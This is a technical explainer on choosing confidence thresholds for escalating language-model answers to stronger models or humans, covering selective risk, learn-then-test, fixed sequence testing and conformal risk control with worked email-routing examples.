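# Statistical guarantees for escalation thresholds in language model pipelines

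## What does it mean to guarantee an escalation threshold?

Many systems that use language models send each question to a cheap model first. A program then computes a score meant to reflect how likely the answer is to be right, and the system uses the answer only if the score is high enough. Otherwise the question goes to a stronger, more expensive model or to a person. The escalation threshold is the cut-off on this score. A low threshold lets wrong answers through, while a very high one escalates nearly everything and saves no money. Statistical methods, most less than ten years old, let an operator use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee on the error rate of the answers that pass it.

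Suppose a company wants each customer email sent to the right department. A small model reads the email and names a department. The pipeline then computes a **confidence score**, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The score could be the probability the model assigned to its answer, a percentage the model states when asked, or the share of repeated runs that agree. If the score is at or above the **threshold**, written λ, the pipeline accepts the answer and forwards the email. Otherwise it **escalates**, which here means asking a larger model with its own score and threshold. If the larger model's score is also below its threshold, the pipeline **abstains**, returning no automatic output, and a clerk reads the email. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this kind of pipeline with three models, cheapest first, to judge which of two texts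 people would prefer.

One model and one threshold are enough to set out the basic ideas.

### Two error rates

Suppose 100 emails come in, the small model's score clears the threshold on 10 of them, and 2 of those 10 go to the wrong department. The **coverage**, meaning the share of cases in which the pipeline accepts an output, is 10%. The error rate is 20% if it is measured over the accepted emails, but 2% if it is measured over all emails and only accepted mistakes count as errors.

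Suppose a pipeline accepts the model's answers to 10 out of 100 emails, and 2 of those answers are wrong. The **selective risk** is the error rate among accepted answers, 2 out of 10, or 20%. The **accepted-error rate per query** counts the same errors against all emails, which gives 2 out of 100, or 2%. It equals selective risk times coverage (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02). Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, equivalently define selective risk as the expected accepted errors per query divided by the coverage.

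A vendor could truthfully advertise this pipeline as having a 2% error rate, even though one in five of the ten emails the department gets belongs elsewhere. Someone who acts on accepted answers without checking them should care about selective risk, while someone who pays for each mistake and has a fixed volume of queries may care more about the per-query rate. But the per-query rate is an awkward measure of quality because a pipeline can make it tiny by accepting almost nothing, however bad the few accepted answers are. The two rates agree only when the pipeline accepts everything or accepts no wrong answers. With full coverage, both equal the model's **base error rate**, μ.

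As the threshold λ falls, the per-query rate can only rise or stay the same, whereas selective risk can rise or fall. Suppose lowering λ slightly makes the pipeline accept 10 more emails. If all 10 are sorted correctly, the per-query rate stays at 2%, but selective risk drops from 20% to 10%. If all 10 are wrong, selective risk rises to 60%. Because selective risk can move in either direction, the simpler calibration methods do not apply to selective accuracy, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Much of the later theory exists for this reason.

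### Why 90% confidence is not 90% accuracy

Accepting answers when the model states a confidence of 0.9 or above holds selective risk under 10% only if at least 90% of those answers are right. This is true of some models but not others, and a model's stated confidence can be too high or too low.

*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on questions about land change in satellite imagery, reports results at this cut-off. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its answered runs, and 84.9% of those were right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did so in 41.3% of runs, with 96.4% right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.9%, and all of those were right. The threshold therefore misses the target with Gemini 3 Flash, where the selective risk is about 15%. With Opus 5.5 it meets the target but escalates 98% of the work.

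Sometimes a confidence cut-off has no effect. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol 41 questions about financial documents three times each. All 123 answers had a stated confidence of at least 90 out of 100, so a cut-off of 90 or lower would have escalated none of them, but only 83% were right. (The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.) Models also err in different directions, so one correction doesn't fit them all. When *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on guessing who wrote a text, the Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-way multiple-choice questions and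 scored the stated probabilities against the outcomes. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

The methods for guaranteeing a threshold do not depend on the score being a probability. If answers scoring above 0.97 turn out to be right nine times in ten, then 0.97 can serve as the threshold, regardless of what the score was meant to represent. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that the score rank answers sensibly, and even a bad ranking reduces coverage without breaking their guarantee.

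A model's estimates of its own success can help rank problems even when they are far too high as probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of solving each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average estimate was 61.7%, but the model solved only 9 (10.3%). A solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, so the estimates were useful for deciding what to attempt first. However, the model solved only three of the nine problems with estimates of 80% or more, and no cut-off would bring the error rate near 10%. A threshold procedure with that target should therefore accept nothing.

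### Why tuning on labelled data is not enough

So the threshold has to come from data. The **calibration set** is a set of labelled cases not used to build the model or the score. The **risk target**, α, is the highest error rate the user will tolerate. If α is 10%, lowering the threshold until exactly 10% of the accepted calibration cases are errors does not guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on new accepted cases.

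This often fails, partly because of sampling noise. Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration cases and its true selective risk is 12%. By chance, more than one calibration set in five will show 20 errors or fewer, so the threshold will appear to meet the target. The search increases the risk of failure because it tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one with an acceptable observed error rate, which favours thresholds whose observed rate happens to fall below their true rate. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, thresholds tuned this way met the target in only 47.5% to 79% of random data splits, depending on the model.

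A guaranteed threshold leaves a safety margin, and the theory works out how large the margin has to be.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A procedure uses the calibration set to pick a threshold, λ̂. Because λ̂ depends on which cases were sampled, any guarantee has to account for that randomness.

The **high-probability guarantee** limits how often the lottery goes badly:

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here R(λ̂) is the true risk at the chosen threshold, for instance the selective risk over an unlimited supply of future emails. The **failure probability**, δ, is the tolerated chance that the calibration set yields a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) states the guarantee in this form and suggests 10% as a representative δ. It achieves the guarantee by running hypothesis tests on candidate thresholds.

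Suppose α = 10% and δ = 5%, and a thousand companies each draw their own calibration set from the same stream of emails. On average, at least 950 of them will get a threshold whose true selective risk is 10% or lower. The others, up to 50 on average, will get a threshold with a higher risk and won't be able to tell from their calibration data. If no threshold passes the test, the pipeline accepts nothing, so the guarantee still holds but the pipeline is useless.

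The **average guarantee** bounds the mean over the lottery:

E[ L(λ̂) ] ≤ α

L is the loss on the next case: 1 if the pipeline accepts a wrong answer, 0 otherwise. The average is over both the calibration set and the next case, so with this loss the left-hand side is the accepted-error rate per query, averaged over calibration sets. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove a guarantee of this form for bounded losses that are monotone in the threshold. Selective risk needs a ratio instead. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, divide the expected number of accepted errors by the expected number of acceptances, and state that a bound on this ratio need not hold for every realised threshold.

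A guarantee on the average risk and a high-probability guarantee do not imply each other. Suppose the target is a risk of 10%. If half of all calibration sets lead to a risk of 6% and the other half to 14%, the average meets the target, but half the users are over it. If 95% of calibration sets lead to a risk of exactly 10% and the remaining 5% lead to 40%, the high-probability guarantee holds with δ = 5%, but the average is 11.5%.

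*Conformal Risk Control* reports how much the risk varied in an experiment on marking polyps in medical images. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels missed, and the target was 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured risk averaged 0.0987, below the target as the theory requires, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of splits had a measured risk above the target. Part of that variation comes from measuring the risk on only 781 images, so the share of thresholds whose true risk exceeded the target is harder to estimate.

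### What has to hold, and what stays uncovered

Both guarantees need an assumption that links the calibration cases to future ones. The usual minimum is that the cases are **exchangeable**, meaning that their order carries no information. Formally, their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering (*NL2RCtrl*, 2026). Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. So do 10,000 stored emails if they are shuffled before the first 500 are labeled to set a threshold for the other 9,500.

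Suppose the 500 calibration cases are pooled with one future case. If their order carries no information, the future case is equally likely to be any of the 501. Its expected loss is therefore the average loss over the pool, at any threshold that depends only on which cases are in the pool. The proof of conformal risk control relies on this step. The standard high-probability results make the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from one source.

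The guarantee does not restrict how the model was built. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) notes that the training data may come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration data and future data share a distribution.

Neither kind of guarantee applies to a single answer, though users may read it that way. Suppose the pipeline accepts 1,000 emails, of which 900 are about billing, with 36 errors, and 100 are about legal complaints, with 64 errors. Selective risk is 100 errors in 1,000, or exactly 10%, so the target is met. But 64% of the accepted legal complaints are in the wrong department.

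The guarantee also does not extend to cases from another source. Emails that arrive in June are not exchangeable with emails from January if a product recall in March changed what customers write about. Sánchez ran the same 41 questions in two conditions, once with only the relevant documents in the folder and once with irrelevant documents added. Among answers that Anthropic's Fable 5 gave with a confidence of 90 or more, 5 of 97 were wrong with the clean folder and 9 of 81 with the cluttered one. These counts are small, and chance could explain much of the difference. But a threshold calibrated on clean folders carries no guarantee for cluttered ones, even with the same questions, model and scoring method.

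### Where the methods come from

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than language models. C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and in 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv described the field as 60 years old. They brought this "reject option" to deep neural networks, under the name selective classification, with a high-probability guarantee. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, they guaranteed a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while accepting almost 60% of the images (an answer counted as right if the true label was among the model's top five guesses). In 2021 Bates and colleagues gave high-probability guarantees for a broad class of losses, provided the risk moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Learn-then-test, first released later that year, removed this condition. Conformal risk control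 followed in 2022 with the average guarantee. It generalises conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators had been developing since the late 1990s, but it requires the one-direction condition again. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to losses that can move both ways, as selective risk does. That extension is delicate. In November 2026 Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which the selective risk exceeds its target under the threshold rule of *LEC* (2025), a method meant to give an average guarantee for that risk.

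## How does learn-then-test choose a threshold?

Suppose the email company labels 500 calibration emails. It wants a selective risk of at most 10% and will tolerate a 10% chance of an unlucky calibration set, so α = δ = 0.10. At a threshold of 0.95, the pipeline accepts 120 of the 500 emails and sends 4 of them to the wrong department. At 0.90 it accepts 220 with 13 errors, at 0.85 it accepts 300 with 24, and at 0.80 it accepts 360 with 36. Plain tuning would choose 0.80, the lowest of the four, because its observed error rate is exactly 10%, but learn-then-test chooses 0.90.

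The difference comes from the burden of proof. Under learn-then-test, every threshold counts as bad until the data show otherwise. The procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues goes like this:

1. List the candidate thresholds λ₁, …, λₘ before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, state the hypothesis that it is bad, meaning that its true risk is above the target: R(λⱼ) > α.
3. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration data. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is good.
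4. Approve thresholds by a rule that keeps the chance of approving even one bad threshold at or below δ.
5. Use any approved threshold, normally the lowest, since it accepts the most cases. If there is none, accept nothing.

The "learn" in the name refers to training the model, which is over before step 1.

### Testing one threshold

Take 0.90 on its own. The pipeline got 13 of 220 accepted emails wrong, or 5.9%. A threshold with a true risk above 10% could still produce a result this good by luck, and the p-value measures how much luck that would take. It is the probability of seeing 13 or fewer errors in 220 emails if the true risk were exactly 10%:

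p = P( Bin(220, 0.10) ≤ 13 ) = 0.022

If a threshold accepts n calibration cases and k of them are wrong, its p-value is P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ), where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent cases that each go wrong with probability α. If the threshold accepts no cases, its p-value is 1.

The number of accepted emails is random, but given that n were accepted, the number of errors among them follows the binomial distribution Bin(n, R(λ)). *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves this by sorting each calibration case into one of three bins: not accepted, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. The cases are independent draws, so once we know that n of them were accepted, each of those n is wrong with probability R(λ), independently of the rest.

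A p-value is valid if, when the hypothesis is true, the chance of getting a p-value of u or less is at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. The binomial p-value has this property. If the true risk is above α, low error counts are even less likely than they would be at α, so the p-value overstates the probability of seeing so few errors. When only one threshold is tested, approving it if p ≤ δ therefore gives at most a δ chance of approving a threshold whose true risk is above α.

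The same test can be written as an upper bound on the risk, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The bound U is the risk at which k or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, write it as a quantile of the Beta distribution, which statistical software can compute directly:

U = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

If all n accepted cases are wrong, U is 1. For 13 errors in 220, U is 8.5%. The bound is at or below α exactly when the p-value is at or below δ, so it does not matter which of the two an operator computes. Here are both for the four thresholds:

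| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Upper bound U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 0.006 | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 220 | 13 | 5.9% | 0.022 | 8.5% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 0.144 | 10.4% |
| 0.80 | 360 | 36 | 10.0% | 0.54 | 12.3% |

The threshold 0.85 fails even though its observed error rate is under the target. If its true risk were 10%, about one calibration set in seven would still show 24 errors or fewer, which is too often to rule out luck at δ = 0.10. With 22 errors it would have passed. Its true risk may well be 8%, which would meet the target, but the 500 emails don't provide enough evidence that it is below 10%.

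When answers are counted only as right or wrong, a more elaborate bound offers little gain over the exact binomial test. Balaji (2026) notes in *Certified by Abstention* that this test is the most powerful one available at its significance level, unless artificial randomness is added. Balaji used several confidence scores to calibrate thresholds for accepting seven open models' worked solutions to school maths problems. Neither the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound described below nor a bound based on betting gave more coverage than the exact test in any of the 21 combinations of model and score.

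The binomial test requires the calibration cases to be independent, and it is easy to break this requirement by accident. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the same 500 maths problems, which gave them more than 2,300 answers to calibrate on. But several models may fail together on a hard problem, so five answers to one problem carry less information than answers to five problems. The binomial p-value is calculated as if the answers were independent, so it comes out too small. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem only once, their bounds on the risk became wider. Balaji avoided the issue by drawing one solution per problem.

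### Losses that are not just right or wrong

Some outputs are partly wrong. A summary might contain ten claims, two of them false, and the operator might want to limit the average share of false claims. The loss is then a number between 0 and 1, and the binomial formula no longer applies. For such losses Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value:

p = min{ exp( −n · h(min(L̂, α), α) ), e · P( Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n·L̂⌉ ) }

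where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

L̂ is the average loss over the n cases, e is about 2.718, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first expression comes from an inequality by Hoeffding and the second from one by Bentkus. Bentkus showed that for any loss between 0 and 1, an average this low is at most e times as likely as it would be if every loss were 0 or 1. Both bounds hold, so one can take the smaller. n is the number of accepted cases if the risk concerns only accepted outputs, or the size of the whole calibration set if it concerns all queries.

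This generality makes the test more conservative. For 13 errors in 220, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is 0.060, against 0.022 for the exact test. A cruder and more familiar form of Hoeffding's inequality, exp(−2n(α − L̂)²), gives 0.48, and an operator using it would reject the threshold. The exact test is therefore the better choice when the loss is binary (right or wrong).

### Why the search needs a correction

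Each test alone approves a bad threshold at most 10% of the time, but testing several bad thresholds makes it more likely that at least one passes. Suppose three thresholds each have a true risk just above 10%, and they accept 500, 5,000 and 50,000 calibration cases. Each set of accepted cases makes up only a tenth of the next, so the three tests are nearly independent, and the chance that at least one threshold passes is more than 20%.

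A bound that is valid at one fixed threshold does not carry over to a threshold picked from the data. For a threshold fixed in advance, the Clopper–Pearson bound falls below the true risk in at most a share δ of calibration sets. But testing a hundred thresholds and taking the lowest one whose bound is below the target favours thresholds whose risk is underestimated by chance, as plain tuning does.

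*Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) computes a Clopper–Pearson bound at every distinct calibration score, picks the threshold with the most coverage among those that clear the target, and states that this carries no finite-sample guarantee. *COIN* also picks the most permissive threshold whose bound clears the target, but presents the result as guaranteed. The guarantee can fail even if risk rises steadily as the threshold falls. The same problem would occur if the three thresholds above had risks of 10.1%, 10.2% and 10.3%.

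The simplest remedy is the **Bonferroni correction**, which tests each of the m candidate thresholds at level δ/m instead of δ. The chance that a particular bad threshold passes is then at most δ/m, and there are at most m bad thresholds, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. This bound holds no matter how the tests depend on one another.

Any rule with this property gives the main theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues:

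P( R(λ) ≤ α for every approved λ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee covers all approved thresholds at once, so the operator can look at the results and then choose among those thresholds on any grounds, such as coverage or cost, without weakening it. Computing a separate bound at each threshold does not allow this.

With four candidates and δ = 0.10, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.025. Both 0.95 and 0.90 pass, so the company can use 0.90. But this result depends on how many candidates the company listed. With a fifth, the cut-off would be 0.020 and 0.90 would fail. Falling back to 0.95 would cut coverage from 44% to 24%. With 20 candidates, the cut-off would be 0.005 and none of the four thresholds would pass.

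Testing several rules increases the calibration data needed even more when the risk target is strict. Lee and colleagues test 23 rules for accepting an answer, with a main risk target of 1.5% and δ = 0.05. A rule that makes no errors must accept 406 calibration answers to pass at 0.05/23, but would need only 199 if it were tested alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the candidate list should be short and well chosen.

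Bonferroni is much less conservative when there are many labelled cases, because p-values shrink exponentially as the number of cases grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 calibration images to test 1,001 thresholds for labelling the objects in photographs. In one of these experiments, the median photograph got five labels under Bonferroni and six under the less conservative method described below.

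Binary search can also reduce the number of tests. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it when applying Geifman and El-Yaniv's older method to identifying molecules. With 500 cases, the search would visit at most nine thresholds and compute each bound at level δ/9.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a more drastic option, choosing the threshold on separate development data and then testing only that threshold, at the full δ. This needs no correction for multiple testing, but it leaves fewer labels for the test. If the company tested on half of its 500 emails, about 110 would clear 0.90, including 6 or 7 of the 13 errors. With 6 errors the threshold passes (p = 0.068), and with 7 it fails (p = 0.13).

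Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried bounds that hold at all thresholds simultaneously, but for their problems these were very loose until the calibration set had roughly 100,000 cases.

### Testing in a fixed order

**Fixed sequence testing** avoids the correction. It comes from clinical trial statistics, where Bauer described it in 1991. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to most permissive. The operator then tests them one at a time, each at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and approves every threshold that passed.

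In the example, 0.95 passes (0.006 is below 0.10), 0.90 passes (0.022), and 0.85 fails (0.144), so testing stops before reaching 0.80. The company uses 0.90 and accepts 44% of emails, compared with 72% under plain tuning. Adding candidates below 0.85 would not change the result, whereas under Bonferroni each one would have made the test harder to pass for all the others.

It may seem suspicious that one can run many tests at level δ and still have a total error probability of δ. The proof takes only a few lines:

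- Call a threshold bad if its true risk is above α. If no threshold on the list is bad, no false approval is possible.
- Otherwise, let λ* be the first bad threshold on the list. Which one this is depends on the true risks and on the order, both of which are fixed before the calibration data arrive.
- Suppose the procedure approves some bad threshold. That threshold is either λ* or comes after it. The procedure stops at the first failure, so to get that far it must have approved λ*.
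- So every false approval requires λ* to pass its test. Since λ* is bad and its p-value is valid, this happens with probability at most δ.

When learn-then-test checks thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first one it fails to certify, it can certify a threshold whose risk exceeds the target only if it wrongly certifies the first such threshold in the order. That threshold is the same for every calibration set, so the procedure needs no correction for multiple testing.

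The proof does not assume that risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. Suppose the true risks at thresholds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 are 6%, 12% and 8%. The procedure will usually approve 0.95 and stop at 0.90, so it never tests 0.85, where the risk is acceptable. The guarantee still holds, but some coverage is lost. The testing order affects only how far the procedure gets before it stops.

Jung and colleagues justify their use of fixed sequence testing by saying that risk tends to increase as the threshold decreases. This is a good reason to expect decent coverage, but the method is valid without it. The candidates also need not be thresholds. *When to Forget* (2026) applies the method to a list of policies for when an AI agent may edit its own context, and the policies need not be nested or have steadily changing risks.

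Jung and colleagues' proof of their theorem has a gap here. They show that the Clopper–Pearson bound holds at one fixed threshold, then substitute the threshold that the procedure chose from the data. This step does not follow, as the previous section explained. The theorem is still true for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, by the argument about the first bad threshold.

The proof requires that the list of thresholds and its order not depend on the calibration data. An operator who chooses the order after seeing the p-values has no guarantee. A less obvious violation is to use calibration scores as the thresholds, for instance the 50th highest score, then the 100th highest. The thresholds then change from one calibration set to the next, and the position of the first bad one can change too, so the proof can no longer rely on a single test at a fixed first bad threshold.

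Balaji avoids this problem by setting the thresholds from scores on the training data. (Bonferroni can remain valid when thresholds are placed at calibration scores. Balaji proves this for a version that counts, and later accepts, only cases scoring strictly above the threshold.) If there is no natural order, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning one from a separate part of the labelled data and running the tests on the rest.

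### Where to start

Testing thresholds in the natural order, strictest first, can be a problem because the strictest ones accept very few cases, and a threshold with too few cases cannot pass even if it makes no errors. When α = 0.10, a threshold that accepts n cases without an error has a p-value of 0.9ⁿ, which first drops to 0.10 or below at n = 22. With one error, it takes 38 cases.

Suppose the company had started its list at 0.99, and 15 emails had cleared that threshold, all sorted correctly. The p-value would be 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21, so 0.99 would fail and the procedure would stop. The company would escalate every email, even though 0.95 and 0.90 would both have passed. Jung and colleagues suggest starting from a value such as 0.999, which works only if enough calibration cases score that high. In Balaji's setting, the smallest accepted set contains nine problems, and at δ = 0.10 a sequence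 that starts there always fails its first test for any target below 23%.

Bonferroni does not have this problem, because a failure at one threshold does not affect the others. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses Bonferroni to set thresholds for a system that decides when to answer medical questions.

In a fixed sequence, starting too low is as bad as starting too high. If the company's list began at 0.85, the first test would fail and again no threshold would be approved. The starting threshold should be strict enough to keep errors safely low but permissive enough to accept a fair number of cases, and the operator has to choose it without looking at the calibration results.

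In their image classification experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues drop every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 calibration cases. With their target error rate of 15% and δ = 0.10, 25 happens to be the smallest number of accepted cases that can pass with one error. The filter uses the calibration scores, though not the labels, so the proof for a list of thresholds fixed in advance does not strictly cover it.

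Balaji's version follows the proof exactly. It uses the training scores to estimate how many calibration cases each threshold will accept, and starts testing at the threshold where that number reaches some multiple of the minimum needed to pass without errors. A simulation, also based only on training data, picks the multiple from a range of 1 to 4. The multiple matters because a single error ends the sequence if testing starts at the minimum. With the risk target set to each model's base error rate, starting at the minimum gave an average coverage of 13%, compared with 21% from Bonferroni and 39% with the chosen multiples.

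The gain was proportionally larger at a stricter target of three quarters of the base error rate. Bonferroni with up to 20 candidate thresholds covered 5% of solutions on average, and cutting the list to 5 raised this only to 7%. Testing a single well-placed threshold covered 10%, and continuing from that threshold in a fixed sequence raised coverage to 16%. These figures come from small calibration sets of 67 to 158 problems, where the choice of method matters most.

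Balaji also tried starting at the first threshold that passes. With the target set to the base error rate, this gave 43%, slightly more than the valid method, but it has no proof of validity because the starting threshold depends on the data.

An operator who is unsure where to begin can fix L starting points in advance and run a separate sequence from each at level δ/L. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this multi-start version of fixed sequence testing to decide when a language model should abstain. The first bad threshold in each sequence passes with probability at most δ/L, so the total chance of a false approval is still at most δ.

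If the company starts at both 0.99 and 0.95, it tests each sequence at level 0.05. The sequence starting at 0.99 fails immediately. The one starting at 0.95 passes at 0.95 and 0.90 and stops at 0.85, so the company can still use 0.90. With five starting points, each sequence would be tested at level 0.02, and the 0.90 threshold would fail, so it is better to use few starting points.

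## Is a guarantee that holds on average enough?

Learn-then-test rejected the threshold of 0.85 for the email company, even though the observed error rate at that threshold was below the target. A guarantee that holds on average can use a smaller safety margin, because only the risk averaged over calibration sets has to meet the target.

How well this works depends on which error rate the company wants to limit. A margin of one extra error is enough for the accepted-error rate per query, and the proof takes four steps. *LEC* states a guarantee for selective risk with an equally small margin, but its proof has a gap, and the guarantee can fail.

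### A margin of one error

Suppose the company decides to limit accepted errors to 5% of all emails, instead of 10% of accepted ones. At threshold λ, the loss on email i, written Lᵢ(λ), is 1 if the pipeline accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. **Conformal risk control**, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses the lowest threshold at which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The sum is the number of accepted errors in the calibration set. The added 1 stands for the next email, which the rule counts as an accepted error because its correct department isn't known yet and this is the worst case. For a loss that can be as large as B, the added term is B. With 24 accepted errors, a threshold of 0.85 passes because 25/501 is 4.99%, so the company can use it. With 36 accepted errors, a threshold of 0.80 fails at 7.4%.

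The proof compares this threshold, λ̂, with one that the company cannot compute:

- Pool the next email with the 500 calibration emails. Let λ′ be the lowest threshold at which accepted errors make up at most 5% of the 501.
- λ′ depends on which emails are in the pool but not on their order. By exchangeability, the next email's expected loss at λ′ is therefore the pool average, which is at most 5%.
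- λ̂ is at least as high as λ′, because a threshold that passes when the next email counts as an error also passes with that email's true loss.
- Raising a threshold can turn an accepted error into an escalated email, but never the reverse. The next email's loss at λ̂ is therefore no larger than at λ′, and its expected loss is at most 5% too.

The rule uses nearly all of the error budget. For independent cases and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which for 500 cases is within 0.4 percentage points of the target. The margin in learn-then-test shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases.

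In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) reduce the small gap that conformal risk control leaves between the average risk and the target. The gain matters mainly for very small calibration sets. In an image classification test with 50 calibration images and a 15% target, their method raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the average number of labels per prediction from 10.77 to 8.92.

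### Where the proof breaks for selective risk

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend limiting the per-query rate when the budget for errors is fixed. If only low-risk cases should be accepted, they recommend limiting the risk per accepted case, as the company's original 10% target did.

Selective risk divides accepted errors by acceptances, and both numbers change with the threshold. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that conformal risk control sidesteps this random denominator. One can remove the division by giving each case a different loss:

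- 1 − α if the pipeline accepts a wrong answer
- −α if it accepts a right answer
- 0 if it escalates

For a fixed threshold that accepts at least some answers, selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected value of this loss is at most 0. With α = 10%, each accepted error adds 0.9 to the loss and each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.1, so nine correct answers offset one error.

But raising the threshold can now increase the loss. When an email with a right answer drops out, its loss goes from −0.1 to 0. The last step of the proof no longer works, because it requires the loss to move in only one direction.

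Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without that step the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) work out how the failure in this counterexample depends on the number of candidate thresholds. Suppose there are 100 calibration cases and the target is 10%. One candidate has no risk, all the others have a true risk of 20%, and losses at different candidates are independent. Each bad candidate then has a 0.23% probability of passing by luck. With 10 bad candidates, the rule chooses one of them in about 2% of calibration sets. With 1,000, it does so in 90%, and the expected loss is 18%.

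Real thresholds are less extreme, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases and their error counts rise and fall together. A separate check is needed to determine whether a one-error margin is enough for real thresholds.

### The LEC rule

*LEC* (short for "linear expectation constraints") uses the one-error margin for selective risk. The rule accepts as many calibration cases as possible while keeping

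Σ (error − α) ≤ −1

where the sum runs over the accepted calibration cases, and "error" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Put another way, the number of accepted errors plus one must be at most α times the number of acceptances. SCOPE, a later method for model judges, uses the same rule.

With the company's 10% target for selective risk, the sum is 24 − 30 = −6 at a threshold of 0.85, which passes, and 36 − 36 = 0 at 0.80, which fails. Of the four thresholds, the rule therefore selects 0.85, which has 60% coverage. That threshold would pass with up to 29 errors among its 300 accepted emails, compared with up to 22 under learn-then-test.

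*LEC* argues for this rule on the grounds that high-probability bounds are too cautious by design. To hold for nearly every calibration set, they have to allow for rare ones in which a risky threshold looks safe. The bound is therefore higher than the measured error rate at almost every threshold, even when calculated with the exact Clopper–Pearson formula.

The experiments used eight open models and 500 random splits of each dataset, half for calibration. That left 5,000 calibration questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and 4,000 from TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. The table gives the average share of correct answers that each method accepted, with δ = 0.05 for the Clopper–Pearson bound:

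| Dataset and model | Target | LEC | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 60.0% | 52.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 5% | 65.7% | 63.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 10% | 27.9% | 13.7% |

LEC's rule accepted more answers in every case, and the average error rate among those it accepted stayed below the target. For OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, for instance, the average was 4.97% against a target of 5%.

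The gain is real, but the methods in the two columns give different guarantees. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound sacrifices some correct answers to protect against an unlucky calibration set. The baseline also searches every calibration score without correcting for the search, so a valid high-probability method might accept even fewer answers.

### A score that carries no information

To test whether the one-error margin is enough, suppose the confidence score is unrelated to correctness. Each answer is wrong with probability 20%, independently of the others, and the target is 10%. Selective risk is then 20% at every threshold, so the pipeline should accept nothing.

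With the calibration cases sorted by score, LEC's rule accepts the top ten if they are all right, because their sum is 10 × (0 − 0.1) = −1. All ten are right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Other ways to reach −1, such as one error in the top 20, raise the share of calibration sets where the rule accepts something to about 16%. Whenever it does, a new answer that clears the threshold is still wrong 20% of the time, which is twice the target error rate.

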